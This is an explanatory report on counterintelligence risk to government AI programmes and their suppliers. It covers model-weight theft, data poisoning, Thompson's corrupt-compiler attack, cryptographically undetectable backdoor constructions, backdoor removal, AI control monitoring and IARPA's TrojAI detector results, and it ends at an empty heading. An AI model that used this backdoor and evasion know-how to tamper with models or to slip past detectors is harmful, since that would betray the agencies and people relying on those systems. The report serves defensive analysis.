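# Managing the remaining counterintelligence risk in government AI programmes and their suppliers

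## What counterintelligence risk means for a government AI programme

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, preventing or limiting spying and sabotage by foreign powers. For most of its history it protected documents, codes, weapons and the people who knew about them, and it now has to protect government AI systems too. Agencies use systems that learn from data to search more images, text and other records than staff could read in full, and they buy most of these systems from private companies. A foreign intelligence service that wants to copy or corrupt such a system can target the agency, the company that built it, or a smaller firm that supplied a component. Probably no one can close all of these routes, and much of the work in this field is managing the risk from those that stay open.

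Counterintelligence covers activities to "prevent or thwart espionage, intelligence gathering, and sabotage", according to Mirriam-Grace MacIntyre (2024), then executive director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads this work for the US government. The former FBI general counsel Jim Baker (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that counterintelligence officers also recruit sources inside hostile services and turn the other side's spies into double agents, so the work is not purely defensive. In an AI programme, it may be more routine. For example, a security team might notice that a contractor's account has been copying model files on a Sunday night, cut it off, and try to find out who was behind it.

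Espionage means secretly obtaining protected information. In an AI programme, the target is often the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A foreign intelligence service that copies them can run the model without paying for the research or computing that produced it.

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or altering a system so that it fails or serves someone else. For example, a foreign intelligence service could slip doctored pictures into the training set of a model that detects aircraft in satellite photographs, so that the model learns to overlook any aircraft with a certain mark on its wing. Altering training data like this is called data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour it produces is called a backdoor. The model works normally until the trigger, in this case the wing mark, appears.

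An insider is someone with legitimate access who can misuse it. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, counts not only employees but also contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who used to have access. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to Congress, David Feith gave the example of Leon Ding, a Google engineer who was quietly setting up his own company in China and stole over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI material. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

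### The six parts of an AI supply chain

An AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies in seven other countries divide it into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. A foreign intelligence service can find something to steal and something to alter in each part.

Training data is worth stealing for its own sake, especially when an agency has gathered sensitive records in one place to train a model. An attacker may not even need access to the stored data, because questioning the finished model can sometimes recover passages of its training data or establish that a particular record was included. Attackers can also alter the data, which is known as poisoning. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) finds that existing practices such as access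 controls and encryption could deal with many of the risks to AI data, but that they do not cover well the data filtering that poisoning calls for. A digital signature proves that a dataset has not changed since its publisher signed it, so it remains valid if the data was poisoned before signing.

An attacker can steal a model's weights, or alter the model by adding a backdoor or by reducing its general accuracy in a way that looks like ordinary bad engineering. A cruder attack hides a program in the file used to share the model, without changing the model's outputs. Some file formats can carry executable code, so a user who merely loads the model runs the attacker's program.

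Software means the libraries and tools developers use to build and run models. Attackers can plant a flaw in a library or publish a lookalike. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, gives the example of a malicious package that attackers uploaded to a public code repository in 2022. The package imitated a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and stole data from the computers of people who installed it.

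Infrastructure is the computing, rented or owned, used to train and run the model. It includes cloud accounts, networks, and the automated pipelines that put new versions into use. An intruder there could copy the model's weights or replace an approved model with an altered one. The intruder could also read analysts' questions to the model, which would show a foreign intelligence service what the agency was interested in.

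Hardware carries mostly the same risks as in any other computer system, but AI also depends on specialised chips called accelerators, which add a risk of their own. They have their own drivers and firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. Altered firmware runs beneath the operating system, where an agency's usual security tools detect little, and could leak the data passing through the chip or corrupt its calculations.

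Agencies may use outside providers for anything from data storage to building and managing the whole system. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a provider can steal the agency's data or tamper with the product before delivery, without breaking into a government network. Other customers who share the provider's machines could also give it a way in.

### How sensitive technology left government premises

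Feith told the committee that during the Cold War much of the most sensitive American technology sat in government laboratories, military facilities and classified programmes, whereas private AI laboratories, cloud companies and data centres now hold a large share of it. The government used to control the sites, choose the guards and decide who could enter. It can ask for similar controls in a contract for a commercial model, but the supplier has other customers, hires in an open labour market and depends on its own suppliers.

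MacIntyre said that foreign intelligence services no longer confine themselves to classified information and now target companies and universities in almost every sector of the economy. Some of their methods are illegal, such as hacking and recruiting insiders. Others appear legal, such as investments, joint ventures and scientific collaborations. Physical security does not stop a foreign service from gaining access through a minority shareholding.

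Many organisations do not know what their AI systems are made of. When Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre held a workshop for people from government, industry and startups, 78% of participants reported that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the percentage is a rough indication at best. But these people were interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop on it, and others are probably no better informed.

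### Why theft and tampering differ

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. An owner who does notice can fix the vulnerability and prosecute the thief, but the copy will still work and can be copied again. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* adds that the thief could pass the stolen model's abilities on to other models through distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one. Those models would be useful even if the stolen file disappeared. A stolen model loses some of its value as newer models overtake it, but time does much less to reduce the harm from a stolen record of an agency's sources or interests.

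A tampered model is different because the owner still controls it. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations name people to replace or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and give them the means to do it. An agency that does this can return to an earlier version and keep working.

An agency can reverse tampering only if somebody finds it, and the attacker will have tried to hide it. Brian Drake, the first director of AI at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, argues in War on the Rocks' *Protecting American Investments in AI* that engineers and users may not notice poisoned data until serious anomalies appear, and may never recognise those anomalies. Without a verified clean copy of the data, they will struggle to work out what happened, and if the corrupted source was unique, the loss may be permanent.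 Withdrawing a model also does not undo the decisions that people made on its advice. Tampering is therefore only partly reversible, and much of the damage can remain. The difference between theft and tampering still matters when an agency decides where to spend effort. Protection against theft depends almost entirely on stopping the copy from leaving, whereas an agency may still be able to recover from tampering if it has kept clean copies and goes on testing after the system is in use.

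### Risk before and after security measures

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the same framework, describes risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Security measures act on one or the other. At a hypothetical supplier, 200 employees can copy the weights of a model that an agency relies on, which creates considerable risk. The supplier then cuts the number to 12 and records everything those 12 people do with the files. Theft is now less likely, but any of the 12 could still attempt it, and the records may only show afterwards how it happened. The risk that remains after security measures is called residual risk.

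NIST lists four responses to a risk. The agency in the example could avoid the risk by not using the model, or by keeping its most sensitive data out of it. It could mitigate the risk further, for example by requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. It could transfer some of the risk by contract, so that the supplier pays if the weights or the data leak. Or it could accept the remaining risk and use the model. In the US government, acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorising official, who must grant an authorisation to operate before the agency uses the system.

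Transferring the risk to an insurer or supplier works less well here than in most of commercial life, where money can usually replace what was lost. A supplier can compensate an agency for the cost of a breach, but the foreign service keeps what it took. In practice, an agency that wants the system reduces the risk as far as it reasonably can and accepts the rest.

NIST says that some failures cannot be prevented, and that an organisation that tries to eliminate them all will waste resources it needs for the worst ones. But where the risk is unacceptable, for instance where it is catastrophic, NIST wants development and use to stop until someone can manage the risk. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

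A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities very well. Baker observed in 2018 that such calculations take time and require at least an intuitive sense of how likely the bad outcomes are, and that AI was changing too fast to allow either. Espionage risk is even harder to estimate because intelligence services, unlike floods, look for weak points in the defences. They also conceal their successes, so the record of past attacks is incomplete. NIST adds that a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer, or may not disclose how it measured it. An estimate of residual risk is therefore often a judgement, even when it is expressed as a number.

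### From avoiding risk to managing it

American security officials did not always think in these terms. *Redefining Security* (Joint Security Commission, 1994), delivered to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence that February, shows the change most clearly. The two offices had set up the commission, chaired by Jeffrey H. Smith, to find a simpler and cheaper approach to security after the Cold War.

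The opening chapter, the Joint Security Commission's *Approaching the Next Century*, describes the older approach as risk avoidance. Planners assumed an all-knowing, highly competent enemy and prepared for the worst case. They gave less weight to cost and to the harm done when people could not get information they needed. The Commission described classified papers kept in locked containers, inside locked strong rooms, within secure buildings, in fenced compounds with armed patrols, and called this overkill even for the height of the Cold War.

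The commissioners proposed a five-step procedure in its place. Officials would first value the asset and judge what its loss would mean, remembering that an adversary may value it differently. They would then identify the threats to that asset, find its weaknesses, and list possible countermeasures with their costs. Only then would they decide how great the risk was and which countermeasures to apply. The commissioners thought an up-to-date threat assessment was the step most often missing, and that without one, people go back to assuming the worst case.

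All this rested on the premise that some vulnerabilities "can never be eliminated fully", and that trying to eliminate them would cost more than it was worth. Money was part of the argument, since security budgets were falling sharply. But the commissioners made an exception for cases where failure would be exceptionally dire, such as terrorists using weapons of mass destruction or an enemy learning battle plans in advance. In those cases they wanted the highest standard of security reasonably attainable, even if an attack was unlikely and protection expensive. Nobody in 1994 was asking whether the weights of a leading AI model belong in that class, but the answer matters because the ordinary balancing of cost against loss applies only to assets outside it.

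Parts of the report are still relevant. The Joint Security Commission called the security of information systems "the major security challenge of this decade and possibly the next century". It also noted that elaborate logs for classified documents no longer deterred anyone, because computers and networks let people copy without detection. Its complaint about contractors was nearly the opposite of today's, namely that the government imposed far stricter rules on industry than agencies followed for the same information. Almost six years after the commission's creation, defence and intelligence leaders reconvened it to review progress.

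### Early warnings about AI programmes

People with intelligence backgrounds began to apply this thinking to AI in public well before most agencies had much AI to protect. In 2018 Baker predicted that nations would try to steal and corrupt one another's AI, and said the question had received very little attention. He suggested that officials draw up a "heat map" of the country's AI assets, showing how vulnerable each one was and what gaps remained. He did not think everything on the map could be safe, because "in a free society, you can't defend against everyone everywhere all the time."

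*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, described AI systems as a new target for attack. The commission wrote that engineers had, with rare exceptions, made protection "an afterthought", and cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, but the result suggests that weak protection was common. The commission recommended that every agency work out how an adversary might attack its key AI systems, and that the government create dedicated red teams, groups of testers who try to break a system before an enemy does.

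Most of the attacks the commission described were carried out by researchers or aimed at commercial systems. In *Poison in the Well*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn (2021) explained why the problem would reach governments anyway. Developers save enormous amounts of time and money by using shared datasets, code and models, so a single corrupted resource can spread into many products. Lohn made the same argument to Congress in *Securing the Digital Commons* (2022), where he said that shared resources are "only as secure as the organization or system that provides them", according to CSET's account of the hearing.

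Drake's article, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and also listed by CSET, is the most pointed of these warnings about what a patient adversary might do. He called venture capital the new insider threat because a young company short of cash rarely asks where the money comes from, and the investor may get a board seat and access to the company's secrets. Investment could also be used to push a good supplier out. A small, public stake taken by a Chinese or Russian state company might be enough to make the Pentagon drop the supplier, turning the government's own vetting rules against it. Drake also expected hostile services to delay attacking an AI system until its users had come to trust it completely. These were informed conjectures, and he offered no case in which a foreign service had used either tactic against a government AI programme. He had firmer evidence about the state of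 preparation, noting in War on the Rocks that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center had last updated its counterintelligence guide for companies in 2013 and that the words "artificial intelligence" did not appear in it.

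## Theoretical limits on preventing espionage and sabotage

The Joint Security Commission assumed in 1994 that some vulnerabilities can never be eliminated. Computer scientists have tried to prove such claims. Their proofs are useful to an agency partly because each one includes the conditions under which it holds. One of the most alarming results, for example, holds only for models far simpler than those governments now buy.

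### Thompson's corrupt compiler

The obvious way to check a program for hidden functions is to read its source code, the text that programmers write. Another program, the compiler, translates this text into the instructions that the computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how an attacker who controls the compiler can make reading the source code useless.

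Thompson first changed a compiler so that, whenever it recognised the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a second password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so he added another change. A C compiler is itself a C program, and programmers use the old version to compile the new one. When Thompson's compiler was compiling its own source code, the second change made it insert both changes into the new version. He could then delete both from the source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupt one would be corrupt too.

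Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. Thompson demonstrated the attack with a compiler, but said he could have used another program that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode, and that tampering would be harder to detect at lower levels.

Inspecting the source code cannot rule out this attack, but a defender can also examine the compiled program. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on the lecture, Thompson carried out the attack inside his organisation, and a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Defenders cannot count on such a mistake, but they can make a more dependable check with a second, unrelated compiler. They use it to compile the suspect compiler's source code, use the result to compile the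 same code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they differ, something is wrong. The check fails if both compilers carry the same backdoor, so defenders still have to trust that they do not, but corrupting two unrelated products in the same way is much harder than corrupting one.

Thompson's argument applies directly to the libraries, drivers and firmware in an AI supply chain. Model weights are a harder case because they have no readable source. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training code, and an agency could have clean copies of both and still receive a tampered model.

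### Backdoors that no test can find

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to pick out suspicious tax returns. The model is 90% accurate in the authority's own tests, but the supplier has built in a backdoor and sells tax evaders the secret of using it. An evader can then get a fraudulent return approved by changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St."

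A government authority may have no way of finding out whether a supplier has planted a backdoor in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as one that lets its owner use a secret key to change any input slightly so that the model answers it differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that finishes in a feasible time can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. A "black-box" tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers, while a "white-box" tester can also examine the weights.

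Their first construction works with any model, and black-box testing cannot detect it. It uses a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify with a public key. The supplier adds a small signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last few digits of some amounts, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree. Seeing the backdoor used does not help the tester trigger it on a new input. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves the network unchanged.

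All this assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption, so an agency that uses encryption already relies on it. The construction's weakness is that someone who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, even if they could not trigger it.

The second construction survives inspection of the weights, but covers far fewer models. It applies to a network with one hidden layer that computes

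h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input. An honest supplier draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them alone, so that training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier draws the gᵢ from a doctored distribution with a hidden direction in it. Adding the secret key to x then shifts each gᵢ·x by almost exactly a half, give or take a whole number. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every cosine changes sign, and so does the answer. The supplier has used the agreed training method on the agreed data and has tampered only with the random numbers.

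The doctored numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone who does not know the hidden direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the two apart requires solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in very high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers assume these problems are infeasible to solve and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A related construction, for a one-layer neural network with a different kind of unit, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of points.

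Training adjusts many layers in current AI models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. The backdoor also has a practical flaw, because anyone who sees an input before and after the owner has altered it can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. The paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is therefore well supported for customers who can only query a model, but neither theorem proves it for a customer who holds the weights of a large language model.

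A backdoor can be dangerous even if it is not strictly undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind modern language models. Even someone with full access to those weights cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Kaneko's own result, which is more favourable to defenders, concerns attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling poisoned training examples, so that the model learns which inputs should trigger it. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Kaneko tested both cases on four language models. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's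 models applied it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93%. With a rule designed to defeat learning, both sides scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

The defender in this argument needs a good sample of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a competent attacker will keep those rare. The theorem also covers only what can be learned from the labels. It does not exclude an attack that builds the poisoned inputs around a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic strength this way. Currently, the backdoors with the strongest mathematical protection can be planted only by someone who can write to the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. That means the supplier, an insider there, or an intruder in its systems, rather than a stranger who posts doctored text on the internet. An agency worried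 about the worst backdoors should therefore care a good deal about who trains its models and who has access to them during training.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a supplier could prove mathematically that it had run the agreed training, using random numbers that the customer had helped to generate. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The method also suits customers who rent computing power better than those who pay for the supplier's expertise, as most agencies do. The customer could also add random noise to each input, which would disrupt a delicate trigger. But the customer has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger one.

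The 2024 paper offers a more general approach and compares it to handwashing, which removes germs people cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from a technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers, going back to zero after 999, but get a random 15% of sums wrong. A user who wants 412 + 305 picks a random number, say 268, and asks for 412 + 268 and 305 − 268 instead. The answers are 680 and 37, which the program adds to make 717. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works without the user knowing which sums the program gets wrong, because it is very unlikely to get most of the attempts wrong.

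Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to check a model's answer to an input when the correct answers follow roughly a straight-line relationship. They pick two random inputs that lie on a line with the original, ask the model about those two, and use its answers to calculate what the answer to the original should be. They repeat this several times and take the median. An attacker could corrupt the answer to the original input without anyone noticing, but corrupting enough of the answers to random inputs to change the result would reduce the model's overall accuracy, which the customer can measure.

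The guarantee holds only for tasks that the customer knows in advance are simple enough. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. In the basic linear version, the model's ordinary errors also grow in proportion to the number of input variables. Nobody has shown that recognising aircraft or summarising intelligence reports belongs to any of these classes, and it seems unlikely that either does. The result shows that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed, but it does not yet give an agency a way to remove backdoors from a language model.

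### Why screening misses some spies

Simple arithmetic limits how well an agency can find disloyal people. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, five of whom are spies, and screens everyone with a test that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. These figures are invented and overstate the accuracy of real tests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spies | 4.5 | 0.5 |
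| Innocent staff | about 100 | about 9,895 |

A test might catch 90% of spies and wrongly flag only 1% of innocent people. Used on about 10,000 people, five of them spies, it would flag on average 4 or 5 spies and about 100 innocent people. Roughly 96% of those flagged would be innocent, because innocent people so greatly outnumber spies. The test would also have only a 59% chance of catching all five spies.

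The agency could give everyone it flagged a second test of the same quality. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, about one innocent person and four spies would fail both. Far fewer innocent staff would remain under suspicion, but the expected number of missed spies would rise from 0.5 to about one. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, because whatever made an innocent person look suspicious on the first test, such as relatives abroad, would still be there on the second.

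A real agency is worse off still, because it cannot measure what share of spies its test catches without already knowing who they are. Foreign services also study the tests and prepare their people for them. Screening is still useful because it narrows 10,000 possible suspects to about 104 and raises the proportion of spies among them from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23. But it would be a mistake to treat a flag as proof of guilt or a pass as proof of loyalty. The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for suspicious network activity, because nearly all network activity is innocent.

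### Why many suppliers mean more risk

Suppose an agency depends on 100 suppliers, and a foreign service has a 1% chance of compromising each of them in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all 100 suppliers escape is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore about 63% in one year and more than 99% over five years. The agency should expect about one compromise a year, even though each supplier has a 99% chance of avoiding one.

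Compromises of AI suppliers are unlikely to be independent, because many suppliers use the same libraries, datasets and cloud services. At the other extreme, suppose that all 100 suppliers can be compromised only through one component they share. The annual chance of at least one compromise falls from 63% to 1%, but any compromise affects all 100 suppliers at once. The average number of compromised suppliers is one a year in both cases.

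Reality is probably somewhere in between. Say each supplier has a 0.5% chance of compromise through a shared component and another 0.5% through its own weaknesses. The chance of at least one compromise is then about 40%. That is lower than 63%, but there is now a 1 in 200 chance that all the suppliers will be compromised in the same year, which was practically impossible when they were independent.

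Correlation also weakens backups. An agency might buy two models from different companies and compare their answers, hoping that a foreign service has not corrupted both. The chance that both are compromised in the same year is 1 in 10,000 if the suppliers are independent, but about 1 in 200, or 50 times as high, with the shared component. An agency can therefore learn little about its risk from the number of suppliers unless it also knows what they have in common. Most of the organisations at the British workshop could not have said what their suppliers had in common.

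### What formal verification can rule out

Formal verification is the best counterexample to general pessimism. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, and the proof covers every input within its terms, including those nobody has tested. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification says. That proof took years of expert work, and the effort required long made verification impractical for most software.

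AI has made formal software verification much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with a firm called Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover 239 small test programs built from those libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, when run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Ruling out memory errors matters for espionage because hackers often use them to break in.

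The proofs partly answer Thompson because they concern the compiled code, and a corrupt compiler cannot invalidate a proof about the machine instructions it produced. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as one reason for working on compiled programs, and presents a similar proof for x86, the processor family found in most servers. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging app down to machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that this proof covers a test program for one-to-one messages, not Signal's whole library.

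A formal proof about software still depends on assumptions outside the proof. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that users must trust the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, as well as the program that checks the proof. A proof about a model of the chip does not cover altered microcode in the real one. Keles wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

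The choice of property to prove matters even more. Thompson's corrupt login program accepted a second password without crashing, so it could have passed a proof that it never crashes. A proof like seL4's would have exposed it, provided that the specification allowed only one password. Specifications can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate a false piece of arithmetic into formal language. The arithmetic began by supposing that 3ˣ = 5, and the system added a requirement that x be a whole number without flagging it. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the false conclusion could be proved from an impossible assumption.

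Nobody knows how to write the full specification that formal verification of an AI model would require. Engineers can define what it means for a program not to crash, but to prove that a model recognises aircraft correctly, they would need a mathematical definition of an aircraft in a photograph. Verification can protect the software that loads and runs a model, closing some of the routes an attacker could use to reach the weights, but it cannot show that nobody sabotaged the weights before they arrived or stop an employee from misusing legitimate access.

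### Why imperfect prevention is still worthwhile

Prevention can still be worthwhile despite these limits. The theorems show that a skilled attacker with the right access could defeat certain checks, but not that every attacker has that skill or access, and a clumsy backdoor remains easy to find for anyone who looks. If the agency with 100 independent suppliers could cut each one's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of at least one compromise would fall from 63% to about 10%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a risk of only 0.01% per supplier. How far to go is the Joint Security Commission's question of cost against loss, which impossibility theorems cannot settle.

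In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) accept that certainty about a model may never be possible, and recommend several layers of defence. The first layers are securing the systems used to build models, checking the training data, and examining the finished model. The last, which they call AI control, is monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful behaviour. AI control is the most interesting layer here because it does not depend on knowing whether the model has been compromised.

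The tax authority could apply the same idea without advanced technology by sending a random 2% of the returns that the model approves to a human auditor. An evader who used the backdoor once would probably get away with it. But if the supplier sold the secret to 100 evaders, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of their returns would reach an auditor, who might well recognise the fraud without knowing anything about the backdoor. Random checks would do much less against a backdoor that a foreign service planned to use only once, for example to hide its aircraft on the first day of a war.

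## Experiments with sabotaged models and simulated intrusions

Only experiments can show how often an agency would catch an ordinary backdoor, because the undetectable-backdoor theorems describe the best attacks that are mathematically possible. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran such experiments for several years in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes how research teams competed to tell sabotaged models from clean ones.

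### How TrojAI made its test models

IARPA designed the programme for a customer who receives a finished model and knows little about how the supplier trained it. The research teams wrote detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate how likely it is to contain a backdoor. They sent these to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen, using machines disconnected from the internet, so the teams could not study those models by hand.

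The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They began in 2020 with image classifiers and later added models that process text, find objects in pictures, navigate simulated worlds or recognise malicious software. To sabotage an image classifier, they added a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier then learned to mislabel pictures containing the trigger, along with its normal task.

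A badly trained model also makes strange mistakes, so a detector might score well just by picking out poor models. To prevent this, the testers kept only models that did their normal task well. In one round with large language models, they also required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. This clearly separated the sabotaged models from the clean ones, but the teams practised on backdoors more reliable than a real attacker might need.

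Only 194 of the test models, about 1%, were large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. The largest had 9 billion weights, while many current models have hundreds of billions. Reese and colleagues say more work is needed on larger models, reasoning models and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. TrojAI's evidence is therefore much stronger for image classifiers and small text models than for the systems that agencies are now buying.

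### How well the detectors worked

Weight analysis, one of the two main methods the teams settled on, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when a team had similar clean and sabotaged models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably makes the model give a particular wrong answer, and treats an unusually effective pattern as a sign of a backdoor. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. It is harder to apply to language models because there are so many possible text inputs, and because a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

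The main score in the later rounds was the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen sabotaged model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In the 2024 round with large language models, four teams scored 1.

The hidden test set behind that result contained only 12 models, too few to show how often the detectors would be wrong in regular use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute then ran the four winning detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably. Scores varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. In the same test on smaller question-answering models, most detectors' scores fell very little, with a median drop of less than 0.05. The weakness may therefore be specific to large language models, although the researchers also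 tested only a few of them.

An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If a trigger works only 20% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, there is an 89% chance that it will work at least once. An unreliable backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant. An agency that tests only for dependable triggers could miss a backdoor that a foreign intelligence service could exploit through repeated attempts.

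Detectors also raised false alarms about clean models. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and someone who knows this can fool it with a patch of grass. Nobody planted this flaw, which Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan, but it looks much like a backdoor to a detector. An agency may want to fix both, but accusing a supplier of sabotage because of a natural trojan would be a serious mistake.

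False alarms would be a bigger problem for an agency than they were in the competition, where about half the models were sabotaged. Backdoors are probably rare among the models an agency checks, so most of the models it flags could be clean, just as most of the staff flagged in the spy-screening example were innocent.

Many detectors also did well only under familiar conditions. A method that worked on images usually needed a lot of reworking for text. Even within one type of model, results depended heavily on settings such as how long the testers had trained the model. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining detectors from the same team, but the benefit was less consistent on models that the testers had held back.

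### Looking inside the model and removing the backdoor

The Software Engineering Institute tried the easier task of recognising when a known backdoor was active. For each of 40 language models, it recorded internal activity on inputs with and without the trigger, then used the average difference between the two to classify new inputs. The median score was 0.993 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and in most cases the signal was already clear after the first four of the model's 32 layers.

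An agency could in principle use such a test as an alarm on a model in service, but the researchers already knew the triggers, which an agency would not. The test's average score was also lower when the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger (0.865) than when it came immediately afterwards (0.998). In a separate experiment, the researchers used a method that requires no knowledge of the backdoor and breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They compared one clean model with one sabotaged to react to the word "playfully", and could not find a concept that corresponded to the trigger.

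A detector's findings also have to convince the people who must act on them. For a 2024 competition, the institute built a tool that reconstructs the trigger in an image classifier as a picture. The organisers showed the results to 100 people and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. When the trigger was a clownfish, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did when it was the texture of elephant skin. An official deciding whether to withdraw an expensive model might often have to rely on a picture that few people can interpret.

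Late in the programme, the teams turned to removing backdoors, partly because of Goldwasser and colleagues' work on doing so without finding them first. Some methods retrain the model so that it no longer responds to the trigger, and others filter suspicious inputs. These methods reduced the danger, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods also tend to make the model somewhat less accurate, with no benefit to the customer if the model was clean.

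According to the report, researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but given the detectors' performance on large models and weak triggers, a clean scan is not strong evidence that a particular model is safe.

Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before critical use, and that organisations check where data and models came from, filter inputs, secure the surrounding computers and keep monitoring how the model behaves. They do not recommend relying on a detector. They also call for more research and describe large language models as "a security crisis". That phrase is strong for a threat they had not seen anyone use at scale, but their results support the narrower claim that defences have not kept up with the growing size of models.

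### How little poison is enough

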